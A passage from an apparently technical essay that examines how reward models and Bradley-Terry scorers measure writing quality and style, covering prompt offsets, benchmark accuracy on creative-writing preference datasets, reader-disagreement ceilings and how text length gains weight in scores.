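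Collecting more of the same comparisons does not fix this. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate value, attention and default tendencies, because many combinations of the three produce the same probabilities. Even if we only want to know which of two texts is better, halving the attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Some defaults also don't worsen the model's fit. If judges consistently favour a familiar format, a Bradley-Terry model can fit this preference perfectly by adding a bonus to the score of every text in that format.

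When labels record only a winner, training also keeps widening the score gaps after the model has the order right. Hong and colleagues found that, in reward models built on two 3-billion-parameter language models, the distance between the internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses grew steadily during training, while the final layer's weights stayed about the same overall size. A gap of 4 may therefore partly reflect long training rather than near-unanimous judges. Soft labels limit this effect.

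To address this, Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average score in each training batch towards zero. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty improved accuracy on a difficult benchmark by more than five percentage points. However, it does little about prompt offsets. A batch contains many prompts, so raising the scores for one prompt and lowering them for another can leave the batch average unchanged.

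### Order and distance

Many uses of a score depend only on the order of the texts. For example, doubling every score, or applying any other order-preserving function, does not change which of ten drafts scores highest. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model does not have to predict choice probabilities accurately. They also show that an ordinary classifier can produce a usable score if it is trained to predict, from a text alone, whether that text won its comparison.

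Even the order depends on assumptions about the judges. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on the economics of choice, says it is well known that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences unless we assume something about how the noise is distributed. Nobody can check that assumption directly, because we can't observe the underlying values. Sun and colleagues assume that judges pick the truly better text at least half the time, and more often as the true difference grows. This fairly weak assumption allows many curves besides the logistic one.

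It still rules out some realistic cases, because it makes the difficulty of a comparison depend only on the size of the difference. Xing gives an example in which this fails. Texts A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time, because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but if judges compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. The Bradley-Terry model ranks items by total wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons, so it puts B first.

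Learning distances as well as order requires the stronger assumption that the logistic curve is correct and the noise is the same for every pair. Sun and colleagues prove that under these conditions, and with enough comparisons, a neural network's scores approach the true values up to a constant. Thurstone's normal curve would give nearly the same distances in the middle of the range. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the normal curve gives A a 91% chance of beating C, and the logistic curve gives 90%.

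Score gaps are less reliable when one text almost always wins, because a small error in the win rate then changes the gap a lot. Raising a win rate from 50% to 50.5% changes the gap by 0.02, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% changes it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues' error bound also grows as win rates become more extreme, and they recommend comparing texts of fairly similar value. This is a problem for style scorers trained mainly on random web pages, because many pairs of such pages are that uneven.

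If every answer in one group beats every answer in another, a Bradley-Terry model fits the results better the larger the gap between the groups' scores, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930, gives an example. For the harder questions, a judge model compared five to eight reference answers, some from real historical texts and some false, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into scores. Often every genuine answer beat every false one. *Chronologic* adds a statistical prior that favours moderate scores, which makes the gap finite but also largely determines its size.

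Underwood and colleagues therefore treat these scores mainly as a ranking and use a second model to convert them to a scale from 0 to 1. They set the scale so that an average genuine answer gets 0.90, and acknowledge that this is a choice, since the figure would otherwise have been between 0.33 and 0.65. Distances on the scale get their meaning from a check against six human readers, not from the original scores. When one language model scored 0.1 higher than another, there was about a 55% chance that a reader would prefer its answer.

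Response times may also provide information about distance. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this to train reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction. *Time will tell* shows that response times can replace some of the assumptions about noise. Response times are harder to interpret for texts, because a long or difficult text takes longer to read however clear the choice is.

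### Are prompt offsets noise?

Same-prompt comparisons don't determine the offsets, so the offsets might be meaningless. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether they are, using public collections of chatbot responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They first measured the between-prompt share, the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. If ratings differed only among responses to the same prompt, the share would be about zero.

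On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share of the variation in human ratings was −0.01 (the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance), so people did not find the responses to some prompts more helpful overall than the responses to others. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64, so a third to two thirds of the variation in their scores came from differences between prompts that did not appear in the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer collection, the share was 0.26 for the human ratings and between 0.45 and 0.65 for 18 scorers. Noise in the ratings may explain some of that difference, because only one person rated each HelpSteer response.

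The free offset in the Bradley-Terry loss cannot fully explain these shares, because three of the six models were trained on ratings instead of pairs. Regression penalises a wrong offset, yet those three models had shares of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.57, much like the others.

### Subtracting the offsets

One correction is to subtract each prompt's average score. To estimate the averages, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write 12 reference responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. They subtracted the mean reference score from the score of every rated response to the same prompt, then selected the top 30% of rated responses across all prompts. The subtraction doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank against each other.

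Subtracting the averages made the selection worse for all six models. With the original scores, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtraction lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was affected most, losing about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Subtraction changed 23% to 50% of the selected responses, and the new ones had lower ratings than those they replaced.

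The same correction worsened the selections made by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which gave ratings directly. It also hurt all six reward models on a test of whether responses followed explicit instructions, and clearly hurt four of them on a test of how fully news summaries covered the important content.

The offsets partly reflected real differences in response quality. Some HelpSteer prompts received better responses than others, and the correlation across prompts between a model's average score and the average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", the scores still clustered by original prompt, but the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the offset that tracks quality therefore seems to come from the prompt and response together. One plausible explanation is that difficult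 prompts receive many responses that don't really answer them, and reward models give such responses low scores.

Most of the room for improvement was also between prompts. Using the ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, while keeping the model's ranking within each prompt, would have raised the selection's average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points.

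### Training the averages

The researchers then tested whether training could improve the averages. They trained small networks to predict HelpSteer ratings, and split the error into two parts, one for differences between responses to the same prompt and one for the prompt's average. One version learned the correct averages, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and a third had no target for the averages at all. The versions otherwise used the same data and settings, with five training runs each. On 1,123 new prompts, the top-scoring 30% of responses had these average ratings:

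| Parameters | Averages used in training | Accuracy within prompts | Rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the version with the best pairwise accuracy selected worse responses than the version that had learned the correct averages. The differences in accuracy are small, but the version with the correct averages selected better responses in all five matched runs. Someone choosing between them with a benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would have picked the wrong model for this job.

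Another experiment compared a Bradley-Terry model with regression models, using 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 for training and HelpSteer for testing. With 1.7 billion parameters, the Bradley-Terry model selected responses with an average rating of 3.042, compared with 3.222 for the regression model that learned the correct averages. Their pairwise accuracies were close, at 66.8% and 68.1%. A regression model trained without the averages still reached 3.162, so missing averages account for perhaps a third of the rating gap. The ratings also contain information about how much better one response is, which a record of only the winner lacks.

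### When an offset is worth keeping

These results do not show that people can trust prompt offsets in general. On HelpSteer2, human ratings barely differ between prompts, so large offsets do not reflect differences in those ratings. Nearly all the reward models also scored responses to longer prompts lower there, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference. Someone filtering these responses by score would discard good answers to long prompts.

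Whether to keep the offsets depends on the attribute too. HelpSteer's annotators also rated other properties, and the between-prompt shares of their ratings vary a great deal:

| Attribute | HelpSteer2 (validation set) | HelpSteer (training set) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Coherence | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Explaining quantum field theory usually takes a more complex answer than explaining how to boil an egg, so a good complexity scorer should have large offsets, and subtracting them would remove much of what it measures. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test style scorers. Some kinds of style are probably like complexity. Formality, for example, depends heavily on the task, but fluency may vary more between writers than between tasks. Before deciding whether to subtract the offsets, a researcher needs to have judges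 rate at least a sample of texts across prompts.

A cut-off chosen on one collection of responses can also keep a much larger share of another. For each of six models, the researchers chose a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same cut-offs kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

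This does not prove that the scores drifted, because HelpSteer2 may contain more good responses. The HelpSteer2 responses that passed had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, about the same as in the half used to set the cut-off. For four of the six models, the proportion of accepted responses with ratings below 2 also stayed within five percentage points of its original value. However, different people rated the two collections under different procedures, so the ratings may not be comparable either. A cut-off carried over from another collection needs checking against new ratings. If the aim is to accept a fixed proportion of responses, it is simpler to set that proportion directly.

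### How far the score depends on the response alone

A general preference model receives both the prompt and the response, but it can learn to rank many pairs from the responses alone, by giving higher scores to generally attractive ones. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, checked this with QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on benchmarks. They took pairs from two of its training datasets and replaced each prompt with randomly chosen ones. The score gaps stayed centred near their original values, so the model tended to score the same response higher even when neither response was related to the prompt.

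Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that attaching random wrong prompts to responses lowered the scores from the six main models by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. This can be reconciled with their previous result if a wrong prompt lowers the scores of both responses in a pair by a similar amount. Each score would then depend heavily on whether the response fits the prompt, while the gap between two scores would depend mostly on the responses themselves.

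Mao and colleagues divide the score into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part. They define the split through the preferences that each part implies, rather than by averaging a response's score over many prompts. A single prompt can dominate such an average. If response A leads B by 10 points under one prompt and trails by 0.5 under nine others, A has the higher average even though B scores higher under nine of the ten prompts. They use the split during training to choose which pairs to emphasise, and report that the resulting reward models generalise better.

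A large prompt-free part is a defect in a helpfulness score, because a good answer to the wrong question isn't helpful, but it may be closer to what a researcher measuring style wants. QuRating, for example, is prompt-free by design. Readers can often tell whether prose is clumsy without seeing the prompt, but not whether its style suits the occasion. A warm, chatty paragraph may be right for a birthday card and wrong for a court filing, yet a prompt-free scorer gives it the same score in both.

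### Scoring against reference texts

A score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of other texts of the same kind. Underwood and colleagues took this approach to style in the historical benchmark. They trained a classifier to estimate when a passage was written, but they did not use its estimates directly. If a language model tries to imitate writing from 1880 and the classifier dates the result to 1907, the imitation may be too modern, or the classifier may have made an ordinary error, since it misdates genuine passages too.

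They therefore built a reference collection of about 43,000 genuine passages. For each imitation, they selected reference passages of similar length published within ten years of the target date. They matched on length because the classifier dates longer passages more precisely. They then calculated the classifier's dating error for each passage and found the imitation's percentile among these errors. A percentile of 97 means that the classifier's estimate for the imitation was later, relative to the target date, than its estimates for 97% of comparable genuine passages were relative to their correct dates.

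A single percentile is weak evidence of how good an imitation is, because some genuine passages are unusual too. But over many passages, the percentiles of perfect imitations would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The benchmark measures how far a language model's percentiles depart from this even spread, allows for the departure expected by chance in a sample of genuine passages, and converts the result to a score out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 for matching the period, and the older GPT-4o scored 19.6.

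GPT-6 Astra did much worse on a second classifier, which distinguishes genuine passages from imitations by language models. It scored 23.7 when its results were processed in the same way. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on period writing scored 88.4, but Underwood and colleagues advise against giving this measure much weight because such training seems to raise it easily.

The percentile method would also work with a Bradley-Terry scorer. A researcher could score a few hundred published obituaries of similar length and report that a new one scores higher than 80% of them. The percentile depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale or adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. With a general preference model, the researcher would have to give every obituary the same prompt, because the scores include an offset that depends on the prompt.

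However, percentiles also remove real differences between groups, as subtracting prompt averages did on HelpSteer. If published obituaries are better written than product reviews, an obituary and a review at the 80th percentile of their own groups are not equally well written. A single text's percentile also depends on the reference group. An obituary at the 80th percentile among newspaper obituaries might be at the 40th among those written by chatbots, if the scorer is biased towards chatbot prose.

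## Checking the score against readers' judgements of writing

A scorer can rank texts consistently and still disagree with the people who read them. To check for this, researchers measure its pairwise accuracy on texts that people have judged. For writing, published accuracies range from below 50% to above 80%. Much of that spread comes from whose judgements the researchers used and how they selected the pairs.

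Many of these studies compare scalar reward models, which return a number, with generative reward models. The generative models are language models trained to compare two texts and write a verdict, with or without reasoning. Their accuracy suggests how much scalar models may be missing.

### Expert ratings of creative writing

Some of the most discouraging figures come from WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026). It contains pairs of texts meant to differ in creativity, style and emotional force but not in correctness. Two writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from product manuals to fan fiction, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the task. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, where 1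 meant formulaic and 3 meant good enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the ratings differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance. The best of three generative models that produce reasoning before choosing, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging taste may require explicit reasoning.

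The 52.7% is an average of eight figures, one per model and language, and it hides a model that clearly beat chance. RM-Mistral-7B was right on 62.6% of the English pairs. The usual 95% confidence interval for an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 0.626 and 1,200 pairs this gives 0.626 ± 0.027, or roughly 60% to 65%. The same model's 55.6% on 600 Chinese pairs has an interval of about 52% to 60%, which also excludes the 50% expected by chance. These intervals assume that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a task or a text, the true uncertainty is larger, but probably not by enough for the interval around 62.6% to include 50%.

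The rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B also look wrong. AceMath-7B scores mathematical solutions, while Skywork-Gemma-2-27B is a general preference model from another company and has about four times as many parameters. Yet on the English pairs, their accuracies are identical to the decimal in seven of eight genres, and both average 46.8% overall. This is very likely a copying error. Leaving out both rows raises the scalar average to 54.7%. It also removes the English evidence for the paper's claim that a 27-billion-parameter scorer does no better than smaller ones.

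The texts are also only loosely matched on length. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, because some of the chosen texts are very long. The standard deviation is 1,802 words for chosen texts and 593 for rejected ones. Always picking the longer text might therefore beat chance, but the paper doesn't report how well this would do. The rating guidelines also allow some objective cues. Their description of a rating of 1 includes writing in the wrong language and starting every paragraph with a subheading.

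Results by genre can show where a scorer fails, but only if each genre has enough pairs. Ying and colleagues report that a single model's accuracy can vary by more than 40 points between genres, and that AceMath-7B scores only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry figures are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre seems to contain only 11 pairs, and 18.2% would mean two correct answers. Random guessing would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time. With 64 genre figures for scalar models, a couple of results this extreme are not surprising.

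English scriptwriting seems to have only 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 untrained language models that judged them scored below 50%, and three got only four right. The models apparently share a preference that the annotators did not have, but 23 pairs are too few to identify it.

### Votes on Reddit stories

Scalar models do much better when they are trained on the same kind of judgements they are tested on. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories posted in reply to writing prompts on a Reddit forum and used readers' upvotes as labels. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later pairs.

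Raw votes are a poor guide to quality because stories posted early collect more votes and longer stories tend to win. The team kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes, paired stories whose votes differed by at least 25%, and required the winner to have been posted later. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. Small scorers trained on about 395,000 and 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy on the test set, below scorers trained on the much smaller clean set.

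The best Bradley-Terry model, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, matched the votes on 78% of test pairs. A generative model that wrote only its verdict did about equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model not trained on the data, reached 73%. With 2,480 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of under two points, so the five-point advantage is real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so newer models may have closed the gap.

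The votes reflect what one forum enjoys. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. Grammatical mistakes did not usually distinguish the losers. A scorer trained on these pairs should be good at measuring how entertaining short fiction is, but perhaps much worse at measuring prose style in general.

Fein and colleagues also tested the scorer on new stories with new readers. Language models from OpenAI wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the stories that the Bradley-Terry model ranked best and worst for each prompt. The crowdworkers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This is weak support for the scorer, though the researchers take it as validation. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, and the scorer had reached 78% on Reddit pairs that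 it often ranked much closer together.

### Experts' edits of AI drafts

Chakrabarty and colleagues got their labels from experts' edits. Their training data came from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models drafted and trained writers then improved. The two versions of each paragraph share most of their content. The edited version is labelled as better, and each version has a quality score from 1 to 10.

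The team trained a family of scorers called WQRM on 1,000 of these paragraphs. The most accurate one learned both to predict the ratings and to pick the better paragraph. It does not use the Bradley-Terry loss, but people use its scores as they would a Bradley-Terry model's. It averaged 74.3% on the team's Writing Quality benchmark, compared with 60.5% for the general preference model Skywork-Reward.

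That average gives equal weight to five datasets, and one of them, Synthetic Mirror, raises it considerably. Each pair in Synthetic Mirror contains a paragraph by an award-winning author and an imitation by a language model, and the author's version is assumed to be better. WQRM scored 99.8% on this dataset, while a commercial detector of AI text scored 100%. Without it, WQRM's average falls to 67.9% and Skywork-Reward's to 53.0%.

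Four of the five datasets also list every pair twice, once in each order, so they have half as many distinct pairs as entries. The repetition tests a judge for position bias but adds no information about a model that scores each text separately. The 144 entries in Art or Artifice are 72 distinct pairs, built from 48 stories on 12 prompts. WQRM's 80.6% on this dataset has a 95% interval of about 71% to 90%, without accounting for stories that appear in more than one pair.

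The study with professional writers is better evidence. Language models wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, then generated 20 revisions of each. Revisions with a lower WQRM score than the original were removed. Nine writers, three per draft, then ranked the original, a randomly chosen remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the original.

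Agreement with individual writers rose with the score gap, from 55% when two versions differed by half a point or less to 80% when they differed by more than three points. A similar study could test a Bradley-Terry scorer more strictly, because each gap between its scores predicts a specific win rate.

### Accuracy depends on whose taste the scorer learned

Fein and colleagues ran their best scorer on the five datasets in the Writing Quality benchmark, which allows a direct comparison of a scorer trained on Reddit votes, one trained on expert edits, and a general preference model.

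| Dataset | What the pairs contain | Source of the label | LitBench scorer | WQRM | Skywork-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Famous author, AI imitation | Assumed | 50.2% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Art or Artifice | Magazine and AI stories | Three experts | 47.2% | 80.6% | 68.1% |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts and revisions | Three writers | 47.8% | 72.6% | 54.2% |
| Style Mimic | Famous author, student imitation | Assumed | 66.8% | 67.3% | 34.0% |
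| LM Arena | Chatbot responses | Crowd votes | 53.8% | 51.0% | 55.8% |

The LitBench scorer is 78% accurate on Reddit stories but near chance on every other dataset except Style Mimic, the only one of these where people wrote both texts. WQRM does well on LAMP, its training data, and on the two datasets that include comparisons of human and AI writing, but it is no better than chance on crowd votes. Skywork-Reward scored the student's imitation higher than the original in about two thirds of the 150 distinct Style Mimic pairs, which is too many to attribute to chance.

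These datasets differ in both their readers and their texts, and the table doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. A scorer trained only on amateur fiction may fail to penalise the faults in a chatbot's paragraph, even if the readers whose judgements it was trained on would have agreed with the experts.

Readers differ in what they value. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the preferences of 101 critics, students and ordinary readers across 1,471 stories. The readers fell into two groups. The mostly non-expert group cared about readability and richness of the text, while the mostly expert group put more weight on thematic development, rhetorical variety and changes of feeling. A scorer can't match both groups' preferences when they disagree, so a figure such as "78% agreement with human preferences" is incomplete without a description of the readers.

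### How much accuracy disagreement allows

Readers within one group also disagree, which limits how accurate any scorer can be. The rate at which two readers agree is not necessarily that limit, but *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats it as one. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this rate a practical upper bound and argues that a model at 65.7% has closed most of the gap.

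A scorer can agree with readers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose the same share $m$ of readers prefers the more popular text in every pair. Two random readers then agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, while a scorer that always picks the more popular text agrees with a random reader with probability $m$. If two readers agree 71.4% of the time, $m$ is 82.7%, which is the highest agreement a scorer could reach.

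At the other extreme, readers might be unanimous on 42.8% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two readers would still agree 71.4% of the time, but now no scorer could exceed 71.4% either. In general, if two readers agree on a share $a$ of pairs, the best possible accuracy against one reader's choices lies somewhere between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If each label is instead the majority choice of three readers, the upper figure in this example rises to about 92%, because the majority picks the more popular text more reliably than one reader does. So the model at 65.7% might be close to its limit or more than 25 points below it.

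For stories, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports agreement of 76.8% to 84.8% between pairs of annotators on 500 comparisons. The best possible accuracy against one of these annotators is between 77% and 92%, according to the formula. Scalar models score well below that range on WritingPreferenceBench, although the benchmark uses different stories and readers.

More readers per pair would narrow the range, because their votes show which pairs divide people. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had about 20 general readers and three readers with graduate training in creative writing judge each pair. It asked them separately which excerpt was better written and which was closer to a particular author's style. A scorer's ceiling should come from the question that matches what it scores, whether style or quality.

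A score can probably match readers' judgements less closely on style than on overall quality. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of 30 Korean essays agreed more on the total score than on creativity or natural phrasing. Agreement also differed by subject among the research reports, at 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

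Benchmark builders often remove pairs on which readers disagree. WritingPreferenceBench keeps only pairs with a majority preference and a gap in ratings, and LitBench keeps only pairs with a clear difference in votes. This filtering makes the labels more reliable and raises the maximum accuracy a model can reach, but it also makes the test easier than many real uses, such as choosing between two good drafts.

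### Does written reasoning help?

Ying and colleagues suggest that taste requires reasoning. If so, a scalar model would be the wrong tool for measuring style. Other tests give mixed results.

| Pairs | Scalar model | Generative model with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 62.6% | 81.8% |
| Stories judged by screenwriters | 54.1% | 68.3% |
| LitBench, public models | 69.8% | 65.1% |
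| LitBench, models trained on its pairs | 78% | 72% to 74% |

Only one of the three reasoning models reached the 81.8% in the first row. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% on the same pairs, no better than RM-Mistral-7B. Reasoning did not consistently help the untrained judges either. OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, scored 48.1%.

The second row comes from *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 500 pairs of story continuations. Every generative model beat every scalar one, even when the scalar model was over four times larger. But the generative models may have had better training data. Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs for them, while language models labelled the scalar models' data, according to the paper's appendix. The scalar result is suspiciously low in any case, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62% on the same pairs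 without any training for the task.

The third row reverses the order. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested public reward models on LitBench, and the older scalar model UltraRM-13B beat RM-R1-14B, which is from the same family as the winner on WritingPreferenceBench. Both models scored around 59% on crowd votes about chatbot responses.

In the last row, a generative model asked to reason did worse than one that answered directly. This may be because Fein and colleagues trained their models to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, and an explanation that sounds sensible need not lead to the right verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right verdict, whatever its reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 60.0% to 64.7% with imitation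 and to 83.2% with reinforcement learning. The labels in that comparison came from a larger judge model, which matched Reddit votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

A verdict can be right for bad reasons, because there are only two possible answers. *EnGRICH* therefore uses 12,000 human-written critiques to train a second model that checks whether a critique covers the points that matter. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored 66.7% on LitBench and 61.9% on crowd votes when only correct verdicts were rewarded, and 69.6% and 65.2% when good critiques were rewarded as well. The model in *UniCreative* (2026) writes its own criteria for each request before comparing texts. The paper reports a score of 80.7%, apparently on LitBench, against about 78% for scalar models.

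Careful training in reasoning probably adds a few points, and the large gap on WritingPreferenceBench doesn't show that scalar models can't judge prose. On LitBench, the choice of training pairs mattered more than whether the model gave a number or a written verdict.

A more accurate judge is not necessarily more useful either. Raychev and colleagues also used their judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the writer with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The ratings came from the larger judge model rather than from readers, so the result shows that the judge that is better at ranking fixed pairs can be worse for training by that model's ratings, but it does not show which stories people would prefer.

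### Recognising a requested style

The studies so far are about which text is better. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether a reward model can recognise which text has the style a user requested. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, with different levels of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then wrote a request suited to each response, and the right answer to a request is the response it was written for. For a question about armed robbery, one request asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use at a safety workshop for teenagers. Language models and some human spot checks confirmed the quality of the items, but readers did not choose the right answers.

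Of 24 models, the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on pairs, picking the right response 69.97% of the time. It did slightly worse on writing tasks, at 67.69%. When models had to pick the right response out of four, where chance is 25%, a much larger Qwen model that ranked all four at once did best, at 49.27%. The scalar model was just behind, at 49.16%.

Some of the drop from 70% to 49%, which Zhou and Li present as a sign that models struggle with several candidates, is expected because picking the right response out of four means winning three comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a model with a 70% chance of winning each would win all three only 34% of the time. The scalar model does better than that because its mistakes cluster in the same tasks.

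A good style scorer can still get a low score on RMGAP. A scorer that doesn't see the prompt, such as QuRating, always ranks the same four responses in the same order. Each response is the right answer to one request, so the scorer must get exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on the choice of four, however well it measures polish. RMGAP tests only the part of a score that depends on the request, which makes it a good test for judging whether a text suits its occasion but irrelevant to measuring polish in general.

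### Would a second scorer agree?

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a particular text's score depends on chance events in training, such as the order of the pairs. Two scorers that are each right 65% of the time could agree on every pair. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only 54.5% of pairs, and an editor's choice between two drafts would depend largely on which scorer the editor used.

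One can measure how consistent a scorer is across training runs by training it several times, with different random seeds or different halves of the data, and counting how often the versions give the same text in a pair the higher score. Published results on writing scorers rarely include this figure, although it requires no new human labels.

In a related test, RMGAP gives each request two paraphrases and counts a model as consistent on a task if it ranks the four responses identically for all three wordings. The best scalar model was consistent on 58% of tasks. The large Qwen model had practically the same accuracy but was consistent on only 16%, so its rankings depend much more on incidental wording in the request.

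A consistent scorer can still be inaccurate. A scorer that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent, and one model in the study was slightly more consistent than the best scalar model but got only 55% of pairs right. Retrained scorers could also agree with each other because they had all learned the same error, such as scoring long texts too highly.

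## How length, formatting and tone enter the score

Long texts can score higher for two reasons. The judges may favour them, in which case the network learns the preference from their labels. Or the judges may ignore length, but the network uses it anyway because the longer texts in the training pairs also tend to be better written, and length is much easier to detect than good style. Formatting and tone can affect the score in the same two ways.

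Better judges or a clearer question would remove the first error. The second would remain even with perfect judges, but it shrinks when the network gets better at detecting style itself or when style and length are uncorrelated in the training pairs.

### How length gains weight that no judge gave it

Suppose we measure style and length in standard deviations from the average, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 across the training texts. Judges choose purely on style. The network can measure length exactly, but it detects style only through a noisy signal, in which the noise varies as much as style itself. The best linear estimate of style is then

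$$\text{score} = 0.39 \times \text{style signal} + 0.37 \times \text{length}$$

Length gets almost as much weight as the style signal, although the judges gave it none. To see where the numbers come from, write $\rho$ for the correlation and $v$ for the variance of the noise, taking the variance of style as 1. The weights on the style signal and on length are

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\rho v}{1+v-\rho^2}$$

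With $\rho = 0.6$ and $v = 1$, the weight on detected style is $0.64/1.64 \approx 0.39$ and the weight on length is $0.60/1.64 \approx 0.37$. Reducing the noise variance $v$ to 0.25 changes the weights to 0.72 and 0.17. The weight on length is zero only if style and length are uncorrelated or the network detects style perfectly.

Using length makes the score more accurate on texts like those in training. The score's correlation with true style rises from 0.71 with the style signal alone to 0.78, so training pushes the network towards using length. But the score then has a correlation of 0.77 with length, while true style's correlation with length is only 0.6. If two texts are equally well written and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one scores 0.37 higher on average. That is almost as much as the 0.39 it would gain if its style were a standard deviation better at the same length.

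The same trade-off applies to reward models, although they are not linear and minimise a different loss. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer response won 56% to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. In reward models trained on such data, this mild imbalance became a strong correlation between score and length. The example above shows how that can happen, although the label imbalance itself could come from either route.

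The effects of the two routes also add together. If the judges gave length a weight of 0.2 in addition to style, the network's weight on length would be 0.57 instead of 0.37, and you couldn't tell from the score which part came from the judges.

The choice of training pairs affects the second route. Wettig and colleagues paired texts of equal length, so length could not help predict the winner. But any bonus the network gave for length also cancelled out, so the loss never penalised it. In the LitBench pairs, the longer story wins half the time, so the loss does penalise a length bonus.

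### What arena votes show about judges

Public chatbot arenas provide evidence about the first route. A visitor types a request, two anonymous chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into one score per chatbot. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added surface features to this model for Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that LMSYS ran:

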